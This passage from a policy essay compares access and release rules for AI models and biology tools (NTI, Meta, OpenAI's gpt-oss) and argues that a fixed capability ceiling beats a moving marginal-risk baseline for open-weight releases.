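Carter and Butchello ask developers to consider misuse before they train a tool, apply suitable access rules and share what they learn. Starting early matters because the choice of training data can raise the risk level, and an API is easier to plan from the beginning than to add later. They also ask funders to offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the rules, pay for new platforms, and support standard licences and better risk assessments. The request to funders is probably the most important, since a university group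 may have nobody to check users after the student who built the tool graduates. Journals and funders would also have to accept managed access, because they often require scientists to publish their data and tools.

Two weaknesses of the framework are that it is voluntary and that developers without access to biosecurity experts have to choose the risk level themselves, using misuse scenarios and examples but no test scores. Checks on legitimacy may also favour scientists at rich, well-known universities over equally honest ones elsewhere. Several of NTI's interviewees called for flexible criteria, and one wanted a person rather than an automated check to judge the information users provide.

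NTI is still much more cautious than Meta. It would allow completely open release only at the "very low" risk level, whereas Meta allows it at "moderate or lower". The labels aren't directly comparable, because Meta's catastrophic outcomes are far more extreme than many of the misuses NTI considers. But the contrast shows that a middle risk level means little without a rule about access. Checking users is also more practical for the tools NTI covers, because a specialised biology tool has relatively few users, while a general-purpose model may have millions.

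### The case for openness

Open weights let researchers study a model's internal workings, repeat tests exactly and adapt the model to problems its developer never considered. Meta argued in 2025 that openness would help outsiders assess its models' capabilities independently. That is a serious advantage over the reports in earlier sections, where METR or a regulator had to rely on the developer for access. If a card for an open-weight model understates its abilities, any competent group can download the model and show that the card is wrong. But this scrutiny comes after release, when it can no longer prevent the harm.

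Supporters also make a political argument for open release. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, calls balance of power "the foundation of safety" and objects to the idea that only a few institutions should control advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reports that he also wants American open models to be the best in the world. Wide access protects people from dependence on a few companies, but it works less well as a defence against biological weapons, because one attacker can cause enormous harm even if everyone else uses the model for good.

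The strongest argument for release at the intermediate level is based on marginal risk. If similar models are already public, withholding another denies researchers its benefits and protects almost nobody. This argument is often correct for a single release by a single developer.

Judging a model only by how much it improves on the best public model fails as a general rule because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose that a score of 60 on some test marks real danger, the best open model scores 40, and developers may release anything up to four points better than the best public model. The next five releases could score 44, 48, 52, 56 and 60, reaching the danger mark even though every developer followed the rule. If each developer's policy had instead set a fixed ceiling of 50, it would have blocked the third release.

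Defenders of openness can reply that a ceiling binds only those who adopt it. If a less careful company releases a model that scores 60, a more careful one gains little by withholding a model that scores 52. This is a fair point once a dangerous model is public, but it doesn't justify being the first to release one. Models with similar scores can also pose different risks, because one that runs on two desktop computers may reach people who could never have used an equally capable one that needs a data centre.

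OpenAI's two comparisons for gpt-oss suggest a better rule, which is that a developer should have to pass both before it publishes weights. OpenAI compared the model with existing open models, which showed how much the release would add, and with a fixed threshold, which limited how much many such releases could add in total. The fixed threshold should count for more. Meta's 2025 baseline rose with every new model, but its 2026 baseline moves toward this rule by leaving out general-purpose AI.
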